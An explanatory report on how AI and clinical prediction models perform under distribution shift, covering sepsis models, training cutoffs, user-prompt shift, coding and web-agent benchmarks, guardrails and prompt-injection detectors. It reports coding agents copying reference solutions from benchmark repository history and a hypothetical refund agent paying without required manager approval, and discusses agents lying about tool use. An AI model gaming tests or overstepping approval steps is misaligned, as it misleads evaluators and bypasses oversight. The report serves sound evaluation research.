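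Changes over time often damage *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes, before they affect AUC. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery, had a stable AUC in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, its predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model still ranked patients well, but surgeons could no longer rely on its probabilities. A successful model can also make its own predictions less accurate, since doctors who act on a warning may prevent the event it predicted.

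Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation at many sites, with reports of how much performance varies among them. But they object to journals that require one external test in every paper about a new model, because researchers may then choose a single favorable site and readers may take the result as proof that the model works in general.

### Local validation and external validation

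In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own historical data before using it. The hospital would then run the model silently, compare its predictions with what happened to the patients, and tune it on the new data. After deployment, the hospital would repeat the test at regular intervals.

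They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where a hospital or company will use the model. They also argue that many models shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. A model that predicts readmission uses information about how a hospital delivers care, so equal accuracy in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be suspicious. After criticism of version 1, Epic moved in this direction by letting hospitals tune the model.

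This is a strong case for local testing before use, and the results for version 2 support it. None of the four health systems could have learned its own alert threshold or precision from the other three. The case for replacing external validation with local testing is weaker, partly because many hospitals have too few patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, two small hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If the cases were split equally, each hospital would need about 11 months to reach 100 cases and nearly two years to reach 200, and by then the model or the patients might have changed.

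External tests can also spare hospitals the effort of trying a poor model. A tenth hospital could have expected a low AUC based on the nine-hospital study of version 1, and possibly an even lower one if its patients were very sick. A good local result gives other hospitals much less information. According to the review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, strong performance on a hospital's own data may reflect overfitting or patterns specific to that site.

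External tests are still useful with tuning, because researchers can test the tuning procedure itself at several sites, as Wong and colleagues did. A sensible order is to first test the model or procedure at several dissimilar hospitals to see how much results vary. Each hospital that wants to use it then runs it silently to see whether the model is good enough there, and keeps checking it afterward.

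### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main reporting guideline for such studies. It covers prediction models built with regression or machine learning. TRIPOD-Cluster, a related guideline from 2023, covers data from several hospitals or other groups. The validations by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, and the Dhaka study drew on both guidelines.

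Two studies can follow the same guideline and still produce results that aren't comparable. Wong and colleagues tested a live model and excluded some early cases, while Dutta and colleagues tested a silent one and compared three definitions of sepsis. To compare their AUCs, a reader needs to know which patients and scores each study counted, how it defined the outcome, and whether the hospital had tuned the model. Van Calster and colleagues also ask developers to define every predictor and make the model available for independent testing, which is harder with a commercial product. Epic offers the full details of version 2's development to its customers, so outside researchers largely depend on hospitals that already use it.

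A complete report also does not guarantee that a model is fit for use. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 guide for researchers, warns that people use the word "validated" inconsistently and may wrongly take it to mean approved for clinical practice. Many models that have been validated in some way still perform poorly. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. After the 2021 study, Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software, and for more open-source models that hospitals could easily test and turn off if they proved useless.

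## Language models tested on later periods and new users

The developers of a clinical model know whose records they trained it on, so they can tell which hospitals are new to it. This is harder with a large language model trained on much of the public web. A partial solution is to use the months after the training data ends as a held-out domain, since the model can't have been trained on text that hadn't been written yet. Researchers have also tested language models on new groups of users. The measured drops in performance range from slight to very large, and they depend heavily on what the tested model is compared with.

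### Finding the training cutoff

A model's *training cutoff* is the date when its training data end. Vendors usually state one, but it can be misleading. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers became much worse. For xAI's Grok-4, that date was November 2024, which matches the company's stated cutoff, although the model's own answer when asked was November 2023. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it was September 2023, but OpenAI states a cutoff in mid-2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, possibly because of different stages of training.

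The date of a measured drop is a poor boundary for held-out data, since GPT-OSS-120B may have read texts from early 2024 even if it learned little from them. Using the latest plausible cutoff plus a margin is safer. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, for example, Zhang and Stadie (2026) limited one test to questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff.

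### Old material with a new date

A recent date doesn't guarantee new content. Someone may repost an old riddle, and a dataset may record when a document last changed instead of when it first appeared. In one test, Thomas and colleagues have models classify two million scientific papers from their titles. The dataset dates each paper by its latest update, so a 2010 paper revised in 2022 counts as a 2022 paper, although a model could have trained on it many times. For software vulnerabilities, Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by using the publication date.

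When a system that searches the web is tested on past events, it can find information from after the event even if its underlying model was trained only on earlier data. Researchers often try to prevent this by limiting searches to pages from before the event. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions each and found pervasive leaks that substantially inflated the measured accuracy. An old page may contain newer text, and the order of the search results can also reveal later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google ranks pages from 2022 with today's algorithm, which may reflect what people have searched for since. A copy of the web saved before the event, searched with tools from the same period, would avoid both problems.

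### What a drop after the cutoff means

A model may do worse on material from after its cutoff because it memorized some of the older answers, because the newer material is harder, or because it knows less about recent events. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, tested nine models on 255 puzzles from a website where people post puzzles for others to solve. All nine scored lower on the 56 puzzles posted in May and June 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 percentage points. Only three drops were more than twice their standard error. Two of those were for models with stated cutoffs in June 2026, so the newest puzzles did not come after their training. Harder puzzles could explain those two drops, but the sample is too small to tell.

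Zhang and Stadie measured how much five leading models improved on a crowd's forecasts, using questions that all resolved after the model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half of the questions. Auditors usually read this pattern as a sign of memorized answers, but Zhang and Stadie attribute it to recency, since a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff. They prove that auditors cannot separate this effect from memorization using only scores and dates.

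Two proposed methods separate the effect of memorized outcomes on a model's score from the effect of its fading knowledge of current events. The first looks for a sudden jump in the score at the training cutoff, since knowledge of current events should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop there. The second subtracts the change in the score of another model that cannot have seen any of the answers but whose knowledge fades at the same rate. To check the methods, two copies of a model were trained on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. The score jumped by 0.052 at the cutoff for the copy that saw the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other.

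Results on real models were mixed. Success rates on dated coding problems jumped by 9.0 points at the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 9.5 points at the cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On forecasting questions, a comparison across companies showed no significant jump for any of four leading models, but it could have missed jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Zhang and Stadie did find a jump of 0.078 when they compared one of the four, GPT-5.5, with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the events.

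Even a partial memory of an outcome can considerably inflate a model's forecasting score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.3², or 0.09. Perfect recall would reduce the error to zero, so the vague memory produces three quarters of that improvement.

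A model may also show no drop after its training cutoff even if test material leaked into its training data. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the cutoff in eight leading models when a language model wrote questions about scientific papers, but it did find one with fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. Rewording coding problems that had shown a decline also removed it. The gap between scores before and after the cutoff is therefore an unreliable measure of either leakage or the effect of a domain shift.

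### Training on one year and testing on another

Researchers who train their own models can avoid this uncertainty because they control the training data. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses a simple design that sets aside 30% of the data from every period. The in-domain score comes from the set-aside data of the periods the model trained on, and the out-of-domain score comes from all the data of later periods. This is a train-to-train comparison, so the gap between the two scores includes any change in difficulty between periods.

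Thomas and colleagues remove that part. They trained a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of three large collections of web pages that begin in 2013. Write L(s, t) for the loss of a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t*, where a higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Suppose a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 2.95 on new text from 2015 and 3.10 on text from 2020. The simple gap is 0.15. If a model trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 3.00 on the same 2020 text, the older model's excess loss is 0.10, and the other 0.05 arises because the 2020 text is harder to predict. This is the test-to-test comparison described earlier, which is usually impractical but feasible here because there is plenty of text from every year.

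In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was also higher when the training year came before the test year, as it always does in deployment, than when it came after. A likely reason is that later pages still contain older words and references to earlier events, while earlier pages contain nothing about later events.

Some of the excess loss comes from changes in which websites the crawler visited, not from changes in how people write. In 2017 the organization that gathers these pages widened its coverage, and the number of different websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

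### Predicting next year's score

Thomas and colleagues also used models' scores from earlier periods to predict their scores in the next one. They did this for each of 19 versions of open models on each of 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents, answering questions about the news and matching legal citations. The last column of the table covers the same exercise on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems with published results for 28 models. All figures are average errors in percentage points.

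| Prediction | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Weighted average favoring recent scores | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Forecasting with the latest score alone cut the error on yearly data by 35% compared with using the historical mean, which is what a benchmark reports when it pools examples from many years. More elaborate forecasts hardly improved on this for yearly data, but they did for monthly data, probably because one month's score is noisier than one year's.

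Models don't always do worse on later data. Thomas and colleagues ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on later articles. On a task that asks which paper a scientific citation refers to, with papers from 2012 to 2025, both did worse on later ones. The news articles were all at least five years old when OpenAI released the models, so the news task didn't test either model on an unseen period. The web may contain more about recent news, which could explain the better results on later articles. In the citation task, the model chooses among all the papers that the same article cites, so the questions would get harder if reference lists grew longer.

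Most of the 12 datasets show how scores vary with the date of the material, which is useful for forecasting, but much of that material comes from before the models' training cutoffs. The programming problems allow a stricter test. When the past scores and the score to be predicted all came from months after each model's cutoff, predicting with the latest score still gave a 39% lower error than predicting with the historical mean. Memorized solutions therefore can't account for all of the latest score's advantage.

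### New users and new regions

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied what happens when the people using a model change. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the English prompts in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal periods;
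- by user group, according to how early people started and how much they wrote;
- by region, using nine cities and states such as Tokyo and California.

Researchers fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets to imitate the replies in WildChat, which produced 81 models. They then paired the training sets with test prompts from a different period, group or region to create 192 shifts. For each base model, they used 100 test prompts per shift, for a total of 57,600 tests.

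For every shift, the researchers trained a reference model on other prompts from the test domain. GPT-4o then judged whether this model or the one trained outside the domain had given the better reply. The table shows how often the latter lost, won or tied. MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap and is close to 1 when they are nearly alike.

| Change between training and test | Lost | Won | Tied | MAUVE |
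|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Different user group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Different region | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as large performance drops, with a 73% average loss. That figure is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy, and a model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. Against that baseline, the effect of time was small, while the effects of user group and region were very large.

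The three rows are not directly comparable because the reference models differ. For the time shifts, the reference model trained on a sample from all periods up to and including the test period. If the test prompts came from the sixth period and the comparison model trained on the first three, only about a sixth of the reference model's training data came from the test period, and about half came from the same three periods as the comparison model's. For groups and regions, the reference model trained only on data from the test domain, and the comparison model trained on none of it. The measured effect of time might have been larger if the reference model had trained only on the test period.

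The reference models may also have had an unfair advantage. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts, but they don't report keeping each user's prompts together in either the training set or the test set. Some heavy users sent the same template many times with small changes, so a reference model could have trained on one version and been tested on another, as with the bursts of nearly identical wildlife photos mentioned earlier. Repeating the experiment with different users in each set would show how much of the 87% comes from unfamiliar groups and how much from unfamiliar individuals.

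### How well measured shift predicted the loss

Seegmiller and Preum measured the difference between training and test prompts in four ways, including MAUVE. For comparison, random samples of prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96. As the time between the training and test periods grew, the prompts became less alike and the loss rate tended to rise. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, and the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, less than the 88% average for regions. Seegmiller and Preum call the relationship between prompt difference and loss rate a correlation but don't give a coefficient.

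The measures failed to predict how loss rates would differ between types of shift. By all four measures, user groups were the smallest of the three shifts, yet their loss rate was twice as high as for time. The Tokyo and California prompts had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the loss rates were 77% and 44%. A company could use such a measure to notice that its users' prompts are changing, but would need graded replies to learn how much the change affects its model's performance.

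### General-purpose and specialized models

The two studies are useful for different decisions. Thomas and colleagues mainly tested finished, general-purpose models, as a company choosing between existing models would. Their score histories can show that a model's performance is changing, but not whether the cause is unfamiliar material or harder questions. Seegmiller and Preum controlled the training data, so they can attribute differences in performance to that data, including any overlap between users. Their results apply most directly to a small model that a company fine-tunes on its own customers' prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one, but both learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about a leading model with far broader training.

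In an OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of the same WildChat conversations. They counted 19 kinds of undesirable behavior and compared the rates with those in real use. Although the prompts were two to three years old, the predicted rates for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 differed from the real ones by a factor of about three on average. That is imprecise, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so it is enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones.

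### Are recent data always the better guide?

A model's latest score was usually the best predictor of its next score, but not always the best way to choose a model. For monthly data, choosing the model with the highest latest score worked worse than choosing the one with the highest historical mean, even though the latest score had a 20% lower prediction error. Much of that reduction was in errors shared by all the models, which don't affect their ranking. When Thomas and colleagues excluded those errors, the latest score's advantage shrank to 3%.

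With yearly data, recent scores did improve the choice of model. On the paper-classification task, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the best historical mean in all 11 years tested, but a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed best in ten of them.

Thomas and colleagues gave pretrained models extra training on one year of text and tested them on the next year. Training on the latest year always worked best for medical abstracts, but for arXiv papers it worked best in only 12 of 18 cases. When they fine-tuned a model to classify software vulnerabilities, using examples from the latest year beat using the same number from all earlier years by 2.6 points on average.

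The most recently measured rates can also be a poor guide when the model changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it answer recent conversations from users of GPT-5.2. Overall, this was no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. But among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was closer for eight. The simulation's worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment differed from the real one. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the worst error from using the earlier model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

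The age of data is also a poor guide to its relevance when the kind of task has changed. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviors, such as lying about tool use, than for the other behaviors. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without agentic work, so giving more weight to its latest months would not have added the missing situations.

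## Testing code, database and web systems on unseen structures

More recent data can't help with situations that nobody has recorded. In software, these often involve a system built differently from every system in the training data. Researchers usually test AI on such systems with the same design as in medicine. That design relies on four conditions, which hospitals usually meet at least roughly.

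- The inputs are comparable. Every hospital can supply a chest X-ray or a blood count.
- A correct answer means the same thing everywhere. A patient who has pneumonia at one hospital would have it at another.
- The sites can stand in for one another. The prediction interval for a sixth Beijing hospital assumed this.
- The boundary between sites is clear. An evaluator can tell which hospital a record came from and keep the whole hospital out of training.

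Hospitals sometimes strain these conditions, as when they define sepsis differently or share patients. Software systems can break them completely. The table gives an example of each failure. (A database's schema is its layout of tables and columns.)

| Condition | Codebases | Database schemas | Interfaces | Permission rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable inputs | Two projects use different languages and build tools | Two databases share no table or column | One system has menus and the other takes typed commands | One system states its rules and the other only rejects forbidden actions |
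| Same meaning of a correct answer | One project's tests demand a particular function name | "Active customer" means a purchase this month or an open account | The right result is a saved draft on one site and a sent form on another | One company allows a purchase that another forbids |
| Sites that can stand in for one another | A small web app says little about an operating system | A shop's five tables say little about a bank's thousands | A public website says little about an internal tool | A system without approvals says little about one with them |
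| Clear boundary | Projects copy code and share libraries | Companies buy the same vendor's database design | Many sites use one template | Several systems take their rules from one central service |

These failures have different consequences. When inputs aren't comparable, a system often fails openly, such as with a missing-table error. When correct answers differ in meaning, the system may run without errors while the evaluator scores it by the wrong standard. A blurred boundary tends to make the out-of-domain score too high. If the tested sites don't represent the next one, the score may be accurate for them but predict little about performance there.

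### One refund at two companies

Suppose two companies each ask an agent to "refund Maria Lopez's last order." At both, her last order was a $60 lamp plus $5 in tax and $7 for shipping, for a total of $72.

Company A has a table of orders with one row per purchase. The agent can find the order with this query:

```
SELECT o.id, o.total
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.name = 'Maria Lopez'
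ORDER BY o.placed_at DESC LIMIT 1;
```

It then calls a tool named `issue_refund` with the order number and $72.

Company B has no table of orders. Its ledger has one row per charge, and the three charges for the lamp share an invoice number. The agent has to add them up:

```
SELECT l.invoice_no, SUM(l.amount)
FROM ledger l JOIN accounts a ON l.account_no = a.account_no
WHERE a.holder = 'Maria Lopez' AND l.kind = 'charge'
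GROUP BY l.invoice_no
ORDER BY MAX(l.posted_at) DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Company B also requires a manager's approval for refunds above $50. The correct action there is to call `request_approval` and stop.

Company A's query produces an error at company B. A more capable agent would read the schema and find the ledger, but it could still take only the newest row and refund $7. Another agent might correctly calculate $72 but pay it without approval. A test that checks only whether Maria received $72 would pass that agent and fail an agent that correctly waited for the manager's approval.

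Giving some of company A's records more weight in training would not prepare an agent for this structural difference between the companies, because none of the records contains a ledger or an approval step.

Suppose company C has company A's tables and company B's approval rule. An agent trained at A and B has seen both features, but never together. It may have learned to refund directly whenever it finds a table of orders. It would then be using the schema as a shortcut for whether a refund needs approval, much as the hospital was a shortcut for pneumonia in the chest X-ray experiments. Testing on new requests at A and B would not reveal this, but testing at company C would.

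### Predicting defects across projects

Software engineers ran into these problems long before they had language models. A defect prediction model uses measurements of code, such as how much of a file changed recently, to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. A new project has no record of past bugs to train a model on, so its developers might want to use one trained on another project.

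In *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Zimmermann and four colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, for 622 pairs in all. The 28 datasets came from 12 systems, including the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer, the database SQL Server and several parts of Windows. A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy all exceeded 0.75, where recall is the share of defective parts that the model finds. Only 21 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

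The direction of transfer can also matter, as it did for the two browsers. A model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76, but a model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of those in Firefox, with a precision of 0.54. Both programs do the same job, but that was not enough to make one project a good substitute for the other. Across all the pairs, training and testing on the same type of product was associated with higher accuracy but had no significant effect on precision or recall.

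The 3.4% figure doesn't measure how much of the models' ability carried over to new projects, because the rule for success was strict and many models would fail it without any shift. Zimmermann also lists six models from earlier work that were trained and tested within the same project, and only two exceed 0.75 on both precision and recall. The 622 pairs also overlap heavily, since they reuse the same 28 datasets, six of which are versions of Apache Tomcat. The study is good evidence that a randomly chosen project was a poor source of training data, but it doesn't measure how much of the error came from the change of project.

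Zimmermann and his colleagues also compared the projects in each pair on dozens of features, such as programming language, number of developers, code reviews and whether the source code was public. They used these comparisons to build decision trees for choosing a training project, and some groups of pairs reached precision and recall above 0.70. Since they found those groups by searching the same pairs, the rules would need testing on new projects.

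All 12 systems were measured with the same metrics, which isn't always possible. Nam, Fu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* that most cross-project studies require the same metrics for every project. Their methods match different metrics between projects, so a model trained on one set of metrics can be applied to another. This removes an obstacle to running the test, but two metrics can behave similarly without measuring the same thing.

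### Unseen databases and websites

Spider, a benchmark that Yale University researchers released in 2018, applied the hospital design to databases. A system receives a question in English and a database's schema, and has to write a query that answers the question. Spider has about 10,000 questions on 200 databases, and no database appears in both training and test, so a system can't succeed by memorizing which table holds the answer to a familiar kind of question. The best early system wrote the right query for about 12% of the test questions.

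Splitting Spider by database keeps much else constant. Every task is to write one query in the same language, and the databases have clear names and modest sizes. A question about Company B's ledger would be a fair test question for Spider. The benchmark could not test the company's approval rule, because its tasks only involve retrieving information, not taking actions.

Mind2Web, from 2023, tests models at three levels of novelty. It contains over 2,000 tasks, such as booking a flight or finding a recipe, that people carried out on 137 real websites. One test has new tasks on websites from the training data, another has new websites of familiar types, and a third covers whole areas of activity absent from the training data. For each step of a task, a model must pick the right element of the page and the right action. The best fine-tuned model in the original experiments got 52% of steps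 right on new tasks, 39% on new websites and 40% in new areas.

Nearly all of the loss therefore appeared already on new websites, and moving to a new area added no measurable loss. The three tests contain different tasks, so some of the 13-point loss may come from harder pages. Still, the separate scores suggest that a site's layout mattered more to that model than its subject, which a single score on "unseen websites" would not have shown.

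Both benchmarks are now more useful as guides for designing new tests than for testing current models, which may have trained on the benchmark examples or on pages from the same websites.

### Public, held-out and private code

SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents, addresses this problem by using code that is not on the web. An agent receives a whole codebase and a description of a bug or new feature, then edits the code. It succeeds if new tests that failed before the edit now pass and the existing tests still pass. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 such tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

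| Set | Repositories | Tasks | What outsiders can see | What the set guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | 731 | Code and tasks | Training on the code, but only through its license |
| Held-out | 12 | 858 | Code only | Tuning an agent on the public tasks |
| Commercial | 18 | 276 | Neither | Tuning on the tasks and training on the code |

The public and held-out repositories have copyleft licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter AI companies from training on the code. The licenses may make such training less likely, but anyone can still download the code. The commercial repositories belong to startups that sold access to them, so a model could have trained on them only if they leaked.

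The benchmark's builders also had to judge correctness consistently across repositories. A working solution can fail a test that expects a function with a different name, so they gave agents a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests use. This makes the scoring fairer, but the benchmark therefore measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification. Working out what a vague request means in an unfamiliar company would be harder.

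Scale AI owns the benchmark. Morph (2026), a company that sells coding models, lists the scores Scale AI had published for both the public and commercial sets by September 14, 2026. The public scores match Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page. The table below shows the four models that ran with the same agent software, mini-swe-agent, on both sets. The margins in the last column are calculated from the published 95% confidence intervals.

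| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The average drop is about ten points, and the ranking of the models changes. The margins of error are probably too narrow for predicting a score on another company's code, because they are calculated as if all the tasks were independent, and tasks from one repository tend to be alike. Scale Labs reports that every model solved fewer than 10% of tasks in some public repositories, while some models solved more than half in others.

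A model can't get a high score on private code by remembering the code or its later fixes. But memory may not explain the ten-point gap, because the commercial repositories also differ from the public ones in who wrote them, what they do and how well they are documented. Any of these differences could make the tasks harder for a model that had seen neither set. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases.

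The held-out set could help separate these causes. Suppose an agent scored 60% on the public set, 58% on the held-out set and 50% on the commercial set. The public and held-out repositories are the same kind, so tuning on the public tasks would explain about two of the ten points. The other eight would come from training on public code or from differences in commercial code. However, Scale Labs says it will not publish held-out results on its public leaderboards, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

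### Gaps that come from the test itself

Some published pairs of scores show much larger gaps than the table does, probably because the runs had different limits. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the current public board and 14.9% on the commercial one, a drop of 26.9 points. In Scale's early comparison, GPT-5 drops only 8.2 points, from 23.1% to 14.9%. The current public score comes from a run with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, while some older runs stopped after 50 turns. If the commercial score is from one of those older runs, as seems likely, most of the 26.9-point drop reflects tighter limits. Claude Sonnet 4's apparent drop from 42.7% to 9.1% is probably inflated for the same reason.

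Keeping a repository private doesn't stop an agent from copying the solution if the test environment includes the repository's history. According to Morph, a bug report in March 2026 showed that the benchmark's test environments contained each repository's full history, including the commit with the reference solution. In 100 tasks with mini-swe-agent and Claude Opus 4.6, the agent looked up the solution 21% of the time. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version of the software produced its scores.

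The tasks can be faulty too. When OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks, its automated pipeline flagged 200 as broken and its human reviewers flagged 249, or 34%. Morph describes one reported case in which the written requirement specifies an empty value but the test only accepts "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. If the commercial set has a different share of broken tasks, that difference alone would produce a gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the history.

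Scale released a second version in September 2026, with 642 validated public tasks. Current agents have nearly solved it. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on the full set and 98.0% on a hard set. Both sets use public repositories, and the page has no commercial board for the new version. According to Morph, neither Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra had an entry on the original commercial board either. The best published commercial score, 51.5%, therefore comes from an older model. It is weak evidence of what current agents can do with private code, and how much their scores drop on such code is still unknown.

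The code completion results described earlier can't fill this gap, because they come from a much older model and a narrower task.

### A guardrail that lost only 2.5 points

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a web study, found a very small gap. It trained a guardrail, a model that checks whether another system's actions break a rule. The guardrail takes a written policy, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step, and a log of a web agent's actions, and determines whether the log violates the policy. The same action can be right in one place and wrong in another. In the paper's example, a shopping site may allow buying alcohol, while a workplace purchasing system may forbid it.

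One dataset matches 733 logs of a single agent working in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with 2,195 policies to make about 60,000 examples. The five domains are a shopping site, a shop's administration pages, a map, a forum based on Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Models were trained on four domains at a time and tested on new examples from those four and on examples from the fifth.

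| Held-out domain | Accuracy on the other four | Accuracy on the held-out domain | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 93.1% | 91.2% | 2.0 |
| Map | 93.6% | 90.2% | 3.4 |
| Reddit | 93.3% | 90.2% | 3.0 |
| Shopping | 93.6% | 91.7% | 1.9 |
| Shopping administration | 92.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| Average | 93.3% | 90.8% | 2.5 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model learned patterns of compliance that apply across domains. They argue that its accuracy would have fallen much further on other domains if it had relied on templates specific to one.

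Another result in the same paper suggests that new domains lower accuracy by even less than 2.5 points. In the main test, the model trained on all five domains, and no log appeared in both training and test. Its accuracy was 90.1%, or 90.9% when calculated from the paper's error count, about the same as the 90.8% on held-out domains. The paper doesn't say whether the in-domain test in the table also kept each log on one side of the split. If it didn't, the 93.3% may be too high, because the model would have trained on some of the test logs with other policies.

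Accuracy was clearly lower without the tested domain in training only for the map, where it fell from 94.0% to 90.2%. It went from 90.7% to 90.2% on Reddit, from 91.1% to 91.2% on GitLab, and from 89.8% to 91.7% on shopping. The two tests sampled different examples, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The small gap is evidence against reliance on cues found in only one domain. It can't rule out cues that all five domains share, which the study could have introduced in many ways. GPT-4o wrote the candidate policies for every domain, and a second model labeled most of the examples. The logs all came from one agent, and the researchers rewrote them with the same short list of verbs, such as click, scroll and submit. A habit of the labeling model would help predict its labels on the held-out map as much as on the shopping site. Testing on a held-out hospital likewise misses shortcuts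 that it shares with the training hospitals.

A simpler explanation is that little of the task was new in a held-out domain. The policy is part of the input, so the guardrail can work without having been trained on a website's rules. It has to compare a policy sentence with a list of steps, and the steps look similar in every domain. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did this with 90.5% accuracy without any training on the dataset. That supports the claim that the skill is general, but it also suggests that these five domains barely test a change of structure. The separation between domains is also weak, because the training data still includes a shop's administration pages when the shopping site is held out.

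Training raised the small model's accuracy, which was 69.0% beforehand. The model may have learned to read policies more carefully, or it may have learned what the labeling model counts as a violation. When people relabeled 287 examples, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, so it is hard to tell from accuracy above 90% which of these the model learned.

In a simulation where the guardrail checked an agent's proposed actions before they ran, it blocked 72% of the violations. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. In the main test, the paper's error counts imply that the guardrail caught roughly 81% of violations, so it missed many that the overall accuracy figure did not show. A more demanding test of transfer would use policies that people wrote for a real workplace and an agent with different actions. Wen and colleagues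 list coding agents and enterprise workflows as areas that still need testing.

### New subjects and new formats

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, September 2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The benchmark changes the subject and the format separately. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the same data: a simple classifier based on word frequencies and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. All three did well on new examples from the usual sources, with F1 scores between 0.966 and 0.988.

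The test for a change in subject matter used 250 harmless prompts and 250 attacks from each of four specialized fields. The table breaks down the two detectors' results by field.

| Field | DistilBERT, false alarms | DistilBERT, attacks caught | Word frequencies, false alarms | Word frequencies, attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
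| Finance | 1.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

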